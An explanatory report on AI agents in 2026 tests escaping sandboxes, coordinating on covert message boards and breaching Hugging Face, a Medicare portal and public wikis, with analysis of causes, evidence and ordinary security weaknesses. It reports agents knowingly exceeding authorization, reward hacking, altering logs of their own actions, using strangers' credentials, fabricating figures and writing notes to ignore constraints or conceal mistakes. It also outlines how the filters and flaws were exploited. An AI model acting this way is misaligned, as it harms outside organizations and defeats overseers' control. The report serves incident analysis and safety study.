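On May 8, an agent in training got a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on Google Drive documents the agent couldn't open. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package service, failed, and accidentally left a file there. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database that it couldn't reach. It left a note in case another agent had the file: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By the next day, other agents had begun to find such notes and write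 their own. OpenAI says the agents built this first message board without exploiting any flaw, because the shared credential already let them write files.

By May 26, agents had found a flaw in the package service that gave them internet access. Around that time, an internal team at OpenAI noticed the message board and the forbidden internet use. Also on May 26, agents in an unrelated workload found six Hugging Face user tokens that people had exposed publicly, and used them to create a repository there. OpenAI has no evidence that this contributed to the July breach, but agents were evidently using strangers' Hugging Face tokens more than six weeks before it.

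ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. On June 26, agents taking the test combined the shared credential with another unknown flaw to make themselves administrators of the package service. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop.

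It continued until late on July 4, when the agents' heavy use knocked the package service offline. The investigation that followed uncovered the administrator access. Over the next two days, OpenAI started a fresh copy of the service, which wiped the message board. It also removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the requests agents could make. When cyber tests resumed on July 7, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know that the message board existed or understand how much the agents were communicating.

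### The attack

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. Shortly after midnight UTC on July 8, agents were back on the internet.

That evening, an agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas where other agents could see it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. On discovering the board, one of them reasoned, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board." The first agent later passed its notes to a new agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent began assigning work to others, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while that agent was active. The agents developed rules for claiming jobs and vetoing risky plans but sometimes ignored them, as when one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object.

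On July 9, agents broke into an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had put online. In a statement to Reuters quoted by Willison (2026), Modal's chief technology officer said the customer had let "anyone on the internet" run code there. Access to the application gave the agents a more flexible connection than the package service did. The agents also found a leaked credential for an account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1, and used the account to store files.

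The next morning, an agent found Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face and shared them on the board. OpenAI counts 14 valid tokens, all with upload permission, while Wijk and colleagues mention two working credentials. The difference hardly matters for the outcome, since a single token with upload permission could have been enough.

Early on July 11, the same agent uploaded a dataset that caused one of Hugging Face's servers to disclose its production credentials. About eleven and a half hours later, another agent got a production worker to run its commands. Within another 13 hours, agents had administrator-level access in several of Hugging Face's clusters (groups of machines managed together). They then downloaded four private code repositories and used credentials for the company's internal network and messaging system.

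Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect that some outside process ended the runs, so most of the attack may have stopped by luck. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

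### Two companies investigating the same attack

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an intrusion by an autonomous agent system but didn't identify the model or its owner. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion by using AI to sort through security alerts. The company found no evidence that the attackers had tampered with public models, datasets, or the software it distributes.

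The intrusion was hard to detect because most of what the agents tried failed. In a later account quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, Hugging Face said that "the successful path was hidden inside the noise" of thousands of failures. Its staff had to reconstruct about 17,600 actions, far too many to work through by hand.

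OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer worried about its own data, and did not yet know that its agents were involved. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, an alert flagged strange activity on OpenAI's internal systems, and responders began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 secrets from the store where OpenAI keeps credentials for its research systems, and took control of a machine that ran the package service.

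On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this is how OpenAI learned it was responsible, because Hugging Face had already revoked credentials during its own investigation. That day, OpenAI blocked the test, removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. Hugging Face had ended the intrusion a week earlier, without any help from OpenAI's monitoring.

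### Why did the agents do it?

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model has ever produced a correct answer to 198 of them. Those 198 are only 22% of the test but account for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Per task, an unsolved one was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be attacked in the intended way. That is more than the share that no model has solved, so perhaps models have passed some of the impossible tasks by cheating. Some unsolved tasks may also be possible. Whether or not a task was possible, its difficulty and a large budget gave agents plenty of time to search for another route, and OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use the board.

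OpenAI describes the agents' aim as finding solutions online, a straightforward kind of reward hacking. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mostly wanted to understand the scorer, the program that marks their work. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to generate the passing answer to any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the answer. They hoped records on Hugging Face would show them how to get past this check.

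Hundreds of agents attacked another company to get around a check that didn't exist in OpenAI's version of the test. They could have received full marks by submitting their answers.

The two explanations overlap. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records. An AI classifier that picked one main motive for each agent labeled about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly seeking solutions or records. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these labels carefully. Still, their account better explains why agents that already had the answers kept going.

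Score-seeking doesn't fully explain the agents' behavior, though. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but would give the others useful information. One coordinator asked for a volunteer willing to accept "permadeath", and an agent agreed. That agent already believed its own score was probably lost, so it was giving up less by volunteering. OpenAI believes that training models to work with helper agents taught them to cooperate more widely, even where it had given them no tool for doing so.

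Many of the agents knew they were exceeding their permission. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one reasoned. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. No outsider was directing them, so these agents were misaligned even in the narrow sense. A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered that social engineering. But in about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

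Training had probably made this behavior more likely. OpenAI's later review found that the research model behind most of the attack had earned rewards in training for probing systems outside its tasks, and that it probed more as training went on. In one example, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time, and received its reward.

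### How good is the evidence?

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. An early set of about 285 transcripts contained only about 30% of the agents' activity, so OpenAI supplied a much fuller set. The investigators believe the final set covers a little over 90% of what agents did on the board. METR took no payment for the work, but the investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

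Wijk and colleagues have much stronger evidence about the attack than about its causes. Almost everything they read dates from July 7 to July 13. The agreed scope excluded the May messages, the reasons for OpenAI's slow response and the events of July 19, so the public account of these relies mainly on OpenAI's own statements. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but Wijk and colleagues say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

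The investigators couldn't read a thousand transcripts of that length in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. That model accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. The analysis agents made errors, and Wijk and colleagues worry that these agents described their fellow agents too favorably. They also can't rule out that the model deliberately misled them. Many of the agents under investigation had tried to alter records of their own actions, with small successes in about 7% of the transcripts.

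Some independent evidence supports the main story. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an outside investigation published in September, reconstructed over 80,000 pieces of attack code from links the agents had left on the public internet. Hugging Face confirmed that the material matched what it had found in July, but it hadn't known about the collection of links. So neither company knew of all the evidence its investigators could have found.

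### Would removing the ordinary weaknesses have helped?

Seven ordinary weaknesses appear in the story. They didn't all matter to the breach of Hugging Face.

| Ordinary weakness | What agents gained | Likely effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| One credential shared by many workloads | The first message board, and a step toward administrator access in June | Slowed them slightly in July, perhaps much more if removed before May |
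| User tokens left public | Permission to upload to Hugging Face | Might have stopped this route, if no usable token remained anywhere |
| An outside application without authentication | A flexible internet connection and a base for the attack | Slowed them |
| A run that continued after the June 27 alert | Another week inside the package service | Exposed them sooner |
| Warnings that didn't reach incident leaders | A restart on July 7 with the main problem unrecognized | Exposed them, and might have stopped the attack |
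| A published flaw still open on July 19 | Control of a machine at OpenAI | None on the breach of Hugging Face |
| Key material left readable | Renewed administrator access at OpenAI on July 19 | None on the breach of Hugging Face |

The last two weaknesses involve the agents' activity against OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI says didn't contribute to the Hugging Face breach. Hugging Face had locked the agents out six days earlier. The weaknesses were still serious failures for OpenAI. The published flaw had a known exploit, which the agents only had to adapt. The key material is the signing key from the earlier discussion of credentials.

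#### The repair of July 5 and 6

The shared credential was the only weakness OpenAI removed before the breach, which makes the repair a natural test. The repair seemed to work at first. On July 6, OpenAI logged three attempts to reach outside addresses through the package service, and all three failed.

The rebuilt service came online at 01:16 UTC on July 6, and agents reached the internet just under 47 hours later, at 00:06 on July 8. The cyber tests were paused for much of that time. The first of the new runs in Wijk and colleagues' data began at about 21:00 on July 7, only about three hours before agents reached the internet.

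One reason is that agents no longer needed the credential. The rebuilt service still answered some anonymous requests, and on July 9 it issued access tokens valid for a year to agents that hadn't identified themselves. Agents could also leave messages, as before, using little more than the permissions they needed to install software. The edge in the earlier graph therefore remained after OpenAI removed the credential.

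The repair blocked the agents' attempts to become administrators of the package service again until July 13, when they found another unknown flaw. But they had broken into Hugging Face two days earlier, so the breach didn't depend on administrator access.

The shared credential may still have mattered. By July, OpenAI had trained the research model in an environment where agents could use a message board and reach the internet. OpenAI found that the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication rose sharply during one of the model's training runs. If each workload had held its own credential in April, with permission to read packages but not to write files, the first board might never have formed, and the model might not have been in the habit of looking for one by the July tests. This is speculative, since agents later found other places to leave messages, but closing a weakness doesn't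 fully undo what a model has learned from it.

The test shows that this particular set of repairs failed, but not how much each part contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and had no comparison group in which the credential stayed in place.

#### Other people's credentials and servers

The public tokens may have been the most important ordinary weakness that led the agents into Hugging Face. The agents needed an account to upload the malicious datasets. They tried to create their own, but OpenAI says it hasn't seen them succeed. The agent that started the board asked the others for Hugging Face credentials at about 08:00 on July 9, and one of them found some about 26 hours later.

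Revoking those tokens in time would probably have delayed the attack until agents found others. That might not have taken long, because agents had already found one such token on May 13 and six more on May 26. Closing the route would have required every user who had exposed a token with upload permission to revoke it, or Hugging Face to find and cancel the tokens itself. OpenAI could do neither, and could only stop its agents from reaching the places where people had left tokens.

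Requiring a login for the application on Modal would have slowed the agents, but they had reached the internet before they found it. According to Swarm traces, they could at first load web pages but not send data or fill in forms. They got around this limit by combining ordinary public web services in ways nobody had planned for. The open application was more convenient than these workarounds, and the agents later used it to connect to Hugging Face's private network. With enough time, they might have found another server to use instead.

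#### The warnings

Stopping the run on June 27 would have ended its agents' work, but that alone would probably have achieved little more than the July repair. OpenAI stopped the tests in July, and the problem returned within hours of the restart.

More importantly, the leaders handling the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board. An internal team had seen it on May 26, 46 days before agents first ran code at Hugging Face, and responders saw it again on June 27. Without that information, the leaders faced what looked like a compromised package service, and OpenAI responded appropriately to that problem by rebuilding the service and blocking the flaw. Had they known that supposedly isolated agents were organizing with each other, they would have had a reason to keep the tests paused until they understood how.

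Fixing this failure seems more likely to have changed the outcome than fixing any other ordinary failure within OpenAI's control. Its effect is also the hardest to assess, because a warning helps only if the person who receives it takes it seriously. The on-call staff in June had considered much the same facts, which looked less alarming then than they do now, and let the run continue. OpenAI says only that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

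### The flaws nobody knew about

Cleaning up every credential would still have left the agents with a series of newly discovered flaws. The main ones were of these kinds:

| Where | Kind of flaw | Part in the breach of Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Package service, June 26 | Wrongly granted administrator rights | None directly, since OpenAI blocked it before the July tests |
| Package service, from July 8 | Let agents reach outside addresses | The way out |
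| Package service, July 9 | Let agents replace a trusted stored file | None, since it targeted OpenAI's own test |
| Package service, July 13 | Let agents run code on the service | None in the first break-in, which had already happened |
| Hugging Face's dataset processing | Disclosed a server's private data | The first way in |
| Hugging Face's dataset processing | Ran commands hidden in a dataset | Control of the workers |

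There were probably more weaknesses. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, points out that the release notes for a corrected version of Artifactory list eight flaws. When agents can find that many flaws in one product within weeks, fixing each one as it appears won't contain the agents for long.

The breach as it happened needed both kinds of weakness, so an account that mentions only brilliant hacking or only sloppy security is incomplete. The agents in these tests would have had no obvious way to reach Hugging Face without the flaw in the package service. The tokens got them to the point where they could use Hugging Face's own flaws. Without those flaws, a user's token would have let the agents do little more than that user could.

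The two lists are also not entirely separate. On July 9, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then went through the package service, which had the outside access that the agent lacked. This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy. The flaw in the service was new, but its effect depended on an ordinary design choice to give outside access to a service that every workload could use. If the service had been able to contact only a short list of approved sites, the same flaw would have been much less useful to the agents.

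How far an agent got inside Hugging Face also depended on the access its credentials gave it. One agent running GPT-5.6 took over a production worker and obtained a temporary credential for the underlying machine. It could read information about the machine and the worker, but Hugging Face's controls blocked it from listing other systems or reading their secrets. Another agent, running the research model, used a different credential from a compromised worker to read a secret belonging to the company's access management tool. With that secret, it could list about 54 further destinations and inspect a whole cluster as an administrator would.

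Both agents got in through the same kind of flaw. The first credential had a narrow scope and gave almost no further access, while the second led to another credential and, through it, to much of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face didn't need to know about the flaw in advance to limit what a compromised worker could read.

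## Have other agents gone beyond their limits through ordinary weaknesses?

The agents that breached Hugging Face were taking a hacking test. In May and June 2026, other OpenAI agents got around their restrictions while looking up statistics, and one of them broke into an Australian government server. Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also reported that agents had attacked real organizations during tests.

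### The German wiki

The Next Web's article *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting* describes a timed web search in five rounds. In each round, the agents had to find a figure for one state or country from a scrambled list. They had 15 minutes for the first round and 60 seconds for later ones. Many had the same list in the same order but worked at different speeds, so an agent that was ahead could pass answers to those behind. One agent posted the figure for Nevada, and another answered that question immediately when it reached it twenty minutes later.

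To do this, the agents needed somewhere to write. OpenAI let them read the internet and tried to stop them from posting by permitting only the kind of request that normally fetches a page. But some very old wiki software also accepts edits through such requests. On May 11, agents began leaving test edits on public practice pages, and on May 24 they started using DSEWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that DSEWiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

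In the week from June 16, agents made about 13,000 edits, or one every 47 seconds. Four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, later documented about 18,000 posts in total, though some news reports gave 15,000 or 17,000. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the agents gave themselves 3,700 different names. It also reports that they were probably taking a hacking test, but the many questions about states and countries fit a web search much better.

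The agents also got past OpenAI's restriction in a second way. One set of questions required a figure from an online dashboard that worked only if the agent could send it data. OpenAI's filter allowed sending data to a few trusted addresses but didn't check them properly, and an agent made the dashboard pass as one of them. The agent posted the method, and four other agents reproduced it within twenty minutes. This was a clearer breach than the wiki edits, which used only requests that OpenAI had allowed. Most other attempts failed, including a search for flaws in the wiki's software.

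A volunteer moderator noticed the unwanted posts on June 2 and repaired the site. During the June flood he deleted pages in alphabetical order, about 100 a day, while the agents created about 400 a day. On June 19 an agent worked out the order and began giving backup pages names that would be deleted last. The moderator restored the front page nine times and spent five weeks cleaning up after the flood ended. The moderator's work seems to have been the main harm, since the wiki invites strangers to edit it and there is no sign that the agents obtained private data there.

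Nobody has explained how the agents settled on this site. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, suggests that training may have reinforced the choice, so that new agents already knew where to look. If so, deleting the pages wouldn't have removed their tendency to use the site.

### Why did OpenAI wait to disclose it?

The flood stopped on June 22, a day after addresses linked to OpenAI first appeared in the wiki's logs. The researchers infer that employees saw the messages and shut down the agents. If they are right, somebody at OpenAI knew about the wiki 75 days before the researchers published their findings on September 4. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), citing two people familiar with the matter, says only that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Both accounts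 could be true if the staff who stopped the agents didn't tell the company's leaders, much as news of the other message board didn't reach OpenAI's incident leaders before the Hugging Face breach.

Until OpenAI confirmed the incident on September 5, the link to the company was a strong inference. About half of the agents' names suggested a connection to OpenAI, and ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that about 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI often uses. Anyone can choose a name or rent an Azure server, but eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* mentions more specific evidence, including related traffic from the service that fetches web pages for ChatGPT.

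OpenAI said it hadn't disclosed the incident sooner because it was similar to misalignment the company had already disclosed and because the industry had no standard for reporting such behavior, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. A spokesperson also told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and wouldn't have belonged in a report on that breach. The researchers also think the two groups of agents were separate, because the wiki agents had internet access by design and never mentioned the package service.

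The lack of a standard doesn't explain why OpenAI failed to warn the people running the site, though it might explain why the company didn't publish a report. Helmut Leitner, who hosts the wiki, told Reuters reporters Satter and Seetharaman that OpenAI emailed him only after they had presented their findings to the company. Reuters' sources said some OpenAI investigators had wanted a broader inquiry, but colleagues, including legal advisers, resisted. OpenAI says its legal team did not discourage investigation.

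No US law required OpenAI to disclose the incident. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two. The European Commission confirmed it had received a report about the wiki but wouldn't say when, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met any deadline that applied.

### More sites and other people's keys

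Volunteers began finding other sites within hours after the four researchers showed what to look for, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). By September 9, Satter and Seetharaman had reviewed findings from six investigators or groups. The investigators they spoke to agreed that agents had used more than ten other sites, and the highest count was 23. The sites included a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, text-sharing services and the link shorteners of two universities.

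The attribution here is weaker. Many investigators matched usernames or strings of text to those on the German wiki, or recognized the same obscure questions, such as one about cancer in Iowa. An identical string is decent evidence that the same group of agents wrote both messages, but a similar question could be a coincidence. Reuters couldn't verify each claim. The University of Toronto, which runs one of the link shorteners, said OpenAI had contacted it about "possible activity".

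Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that software developer Kenneth DeGraff found agents searching the web for exposed access keys and using them to collect data from an FBI crime-statistics site. Somebody had left one of the keys on an obscure GitHub page. The statistics are public and almost anyone can get a key, so the agents avoided a limit on automated use but didn't reach anything secret. Still, they evidently went looking for other people's credentials without having been assigned to hack anything.

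The agents again exposed a key. They sent many of their requests through a Vanderbilt University web page, and the university's public statistics recorded those requests, including one user's key. Anyone who opened the statistics, including another agent, could have copied the key.

### US government websites

On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had taken public information from two websites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, and from the Census Bureau. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the company found no use of SEC credentials, no access to non-public information and no changes to SEC systems. On that account, the agents' behavior was unexpected but not an intrusion.

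On the same day, Transluce, a lab that evaluates AI models, reported that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had attempted a rudimentary attack on the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attack failed, and the department found no effect on its website or databases. Transluce also found unwanted activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce Departments and at government sites in five states, but said it couldn't clearly attribute all of this to OpenAI. The activity OpenAI confirmed in the US cases was harmless, and the report of the one attack relies on Transluce's inference.

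### The Medicare portal

The evidence from Australia is much firmer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. An internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards for public models, was assigned to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

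Early on June 19, Australian time, the agent found a flaw that let it run instructions on the portal's server without an account or password. It read parts of program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records or credentials, deleted anything, or set up lasting access. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that no personal information "is believed to have been accessed at this stage".

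*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that some of the files were not public, so this was a real intrusion, and both OpenAI and the Australian government say that OpenAI's agent was responsible. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been affected.

The damage was probably small because the agent was looking for spending statistics. An agent with worse aims could have used the same flaw to explore the server further or try to stay on it.

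Both organizations were slow to respond. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", but didn't notify Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until September 10. That was 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI learned of it. The warning went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it about 36 hours later. The agency confirmed the flaw on September 15. Until then, anyone else who found the flaw could presumably have used it too.

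### What OpenAI disclosed in September and October

In mid-September, OpenAI published a voluntary framework for disclosing misalignment, along with its first six cases. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes several that depended on what the agents could access. A model looking for earnings figures in a California county used exposed credentials without authorization, still couldn't find the figures, and made some up. Other agents, which had been told to use only local files, uploaded files to public websites when they couldn't open each other's. Another model had calculated an answer itself but needed a web page to cite, so it put a file online and cited that.

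Two cases involved notes that models wrote to themselves. During training, an unreleased version of OpenAI's Astra model left notes telling its future self to disregard its normal constraints. In one, it wrote that it should "feel no obligation to be subservient". OpenAI found this 27 times, which one of its researchers called relatively infrequent but concerning. In the other case, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes advising itself to conceal mistakes and to be transparent "only if asked". These notes come closer to a lasting hidden aim than anything on the wiki, because they could carry an intention from one session into the next. But the notes alone don't show that either model acted on them in a later session.

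By mid-October the list had grown to 19 cases, most from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the four newest all happened in June, and that OpenAI didn't learn of three of them until August or September. OpenAI rated two of the four as critical. In one, an agent got around the controls that had blocked it and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from an unnamed government website. In its written reasoning, the agent questioned several times whether this was ethical. In the other, a model researching public data accessed and changed live internal systems.

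In the third case, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet during a test and used the funds to complete its task, though the testers hadn't given it the wallet. It reasoned that the wallet's details were public, so the money was "effectively abandoned". This is better evidence than anything described earlier that agents will spend other people's money, but the model doesn't seem to have been saving up for a later plan.

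The grading may have encouraged such behavior. In the hospital-bed case, the AI model that graded the agent's work accepted some of the improperly obtained answers and rejected others. Forlini also cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who argues that when a scoring program misses a successful cheat, it rewards the cheat and makes it more likely next time.

OpenAI already had a warning about persistence. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20, explains that models that can work for a long time also have more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The company had paused internal access to one such model after seeing new kinds of failure that its tests had missed. After the later discoveries, it blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation and extended its monitoring to all of that traffic. If the block holds,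 it should prevent another DSEWiki, but it makes web research harder to test realistically.

### Tests by AISI, Anthropic and Meta

For its hacking test, AISI turned off the developers' cyber safeguards and gave the agents permission to be on the internet. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* points out that the agents therefore didn't break out of a sandbox. But AISI found that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, using the leaked GitHub token described earlier.

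*Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 offered malicious code to a public open-source project, then created several accounts to pressure the developers into accepting it. It also emailed malware to two people and left material behind for other agents to use. Open-source projects have to take suggestions from strangers, so the agent could attempt much of this without exploiting a software flaw. No one specifically told it to deceive people. According to AISI's technical paper, as quoted by Willison, the attempts failed and caused no known harm. The model held back at least once, when it decided against attacking PyPI, a widely used source of Python software.

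AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems on July 28 and contained the problem within about an hour. But the activity had begun up to three days earlier, and the institute acknowledged that it should have been monitoring the agents in real time. About 8% of the runs were bad. That rate is high, but the agents had been assigned to hack and had no cyber safeguards, so it shouldn't be applied to ordinary use.

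The incidents at Anthropic and Meta had a more mundane cause. Both developers suffered the same failure because they relied on the same supplier, Irregular, which tests the security of AI models. Claude models got into the systems of three organizations, one of them a cybersecurity firm, from an outside environment that belonged to Irregular. Meta then reported that its Muse Spark 1.1 had breached an unnamed company during the same test, and attributed the breach to a misconfiguration at Irregular. Cimpanu calls these incidents escapes, which is misleading because the models already had a working internet connection.

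Cimpanu also quotes an August 6 joke by Willison that Google's Gemini needed to catch up with the others. Google's absence from the list at that point means little, because the public didn't know about the wiki or the Medicare portal then either.

### What recurs

The episodes differ a lot in severity and in how well anyone has established who was responsible.

| Episode | What the agents obtained | Link to the developer | Who noticed first |
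|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki | Edits to public pages | OpenAI confirmed it | A moderator, after nine days |
| Other wikis and text-sharing sites | Edits to public pages | Mostly inference | Outside researchers |
| FBI crime statistics | Public data, with other people's keys | Inference | An outside researcher |
| SEC and Census Bureau | Public data | OpenAI confirmed it | Probably OpenAI, with details from Transluce |
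| Education Department | Nothing | Inference | Transluce |
| Medicare portal | Non-public files | OpenAI confirmed it | OpenAI, within 54 days |
| Hospital-bed data | Data behind an access control | OpenAI confirmed it | OpenAI |
| AISI's test | Nothing, as far as AISI knows | Both developers confirmed it | AISI, within three days |
| Irregular's test | Access to four organizations' systems | Anthropic and Meta confirmed it | Anthropic, for three of the four |

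In several cases the agents had more access than the people in charge believed. OpenAI thought its wiki agents could only read, and Anthropic and Meta were using a test environment that was mistakenly connected to the internet. AISI knew its agents were online but didn't know what they were doing there. A misaligned agent would have benefited from the same mistakes. It could have stored instructions for later sessions on a public wiki as easily as the test-taking agents stored answers there.

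TNW argues that the task can't be the problem, since agents with a plain lookup assignment behaved much like those with a hacking assignment. Agents clearly don't need a hacking assignment to behave this way, but the task still seems to matter. OpenAI's test gave many agents the same questions in the same order with a minute to answer, which made cheating easy and useful. Giving each agent the questions in a different order would have removed much of the reason to use the wiki, even if the agents could write to it.

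Outsiders found many of the cases before OpenAI disclosed them, but they could search only the public web. Nobody outside OpenAI and the Australian government could have found the Medicare breach by doing that, so other intrusions like it may well appear only in developers' own records. Those records are of little use if they go unread for two months. AISI caught its agents within three days because it noticed odd traffic leaving its network. Alibaba's first sign of trouble also came from network monitoring, through a firewall alert.

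## What can incident records tell us about misaligned agents?

Several groups have collected reports of agents that went wrong, including many of the cases described so far. Most of the real harm in these collections seems to have been accidental. Accidents can still point to weaknesses that a misaligned agent could use, but we can't tell from the collections how often agents cause harm or how many agents are misaligned.

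### How researchers collected the cases

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes ROGUE-AI, a project that collects public reports of agent incidents and reruns them in simulation. AI agents searched the web and found 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Other agents compared each record with the most detailed source they could open, such as a company's own account, and corrected 76 records. Two records conflicted with their sources. In one, a headline attributed the deletion of a finished season of a Swedish television show to an AI agent, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

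The team kept 199 incidents in which the agent chose the action that caused the harm. In 89 of them, researchers demonstrated an attack on a real product, usually by prompt injection. Another 72 caused real-world harm. Only two of these 72 were prompt injections, and 62 had no attacker.

| Cause | What the agent did | Cases, out of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Acted on the wrong database, folder, recipient or amount | 23 |
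| Unchecked authority | Did roughly what the user asked, but took a major step that a person would have had to confirm | 21 |
| Goal overreach | Left its scope, tampered with tests or escaped a sandbox to reach its goal | 10 |
| Disregarded instruction | Broke an explicit rule, such as a code freeze | 7 |
| Other | Various, including following planted text | 11 |

The difference between the top two causes means very little. Two AI models labeled each incident, and a third settled their disagreements. When that third model labeled the 72 cases again without seeing the earlier labels, it chose a different cause in 17 of them. The labelers also used "unchecked authority" only when no other cause fit.

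*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) draws on a wider range of sources, 17 kinds in all, including security advisories, legal records and the press. It contains 487 records from 2022 to September 2026, with duplicates merged. Each record must have a working link and a word-for-word quotation. The registry notes separately how an event became public and whether it harmed anyone. Real harm occurred in 87 of the 92 failures without an attacker, but in only five of the 285 vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations. The overall share of harmful records, 38%, therefore depends mostly on how much security researchers published.

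The registry also lacks more basic information needed to study stray keys and broad permissions. The agent's level of tool access is unknown for all 487 records, because the public sources rarely report it.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* deals more directly with misalignment. It lists only cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intention. In June 2026, before the breach of Hugging Face, it listed 44. Eighteen came from METR's own tests and two from companies that shared them anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's system cards. Other developers may have published less, so these counts don't show that Anthropic's models behave worst.

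METR had an AI model score how far each agent knowingly overstepped and how hard it tried to hide this. In 25 of 44 cases the agent did both, and in five it took steps that might have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case. But METR picked the most interesting of more than 100 successful cheats in its own tests, so the 25 cases are weak evidence of how often cheating agents hide what they do.

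Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London searched for cases on X, collecting 3.39 million posts that mentioned AI and a problem and included an image or a link to a chat. AI models narrowed these to 895 credible reports, and merging duplicates left 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. On a trial set of 52 posts, the scoring model agreed with the human consensus about as well as the two human reviewers agreed with each other.

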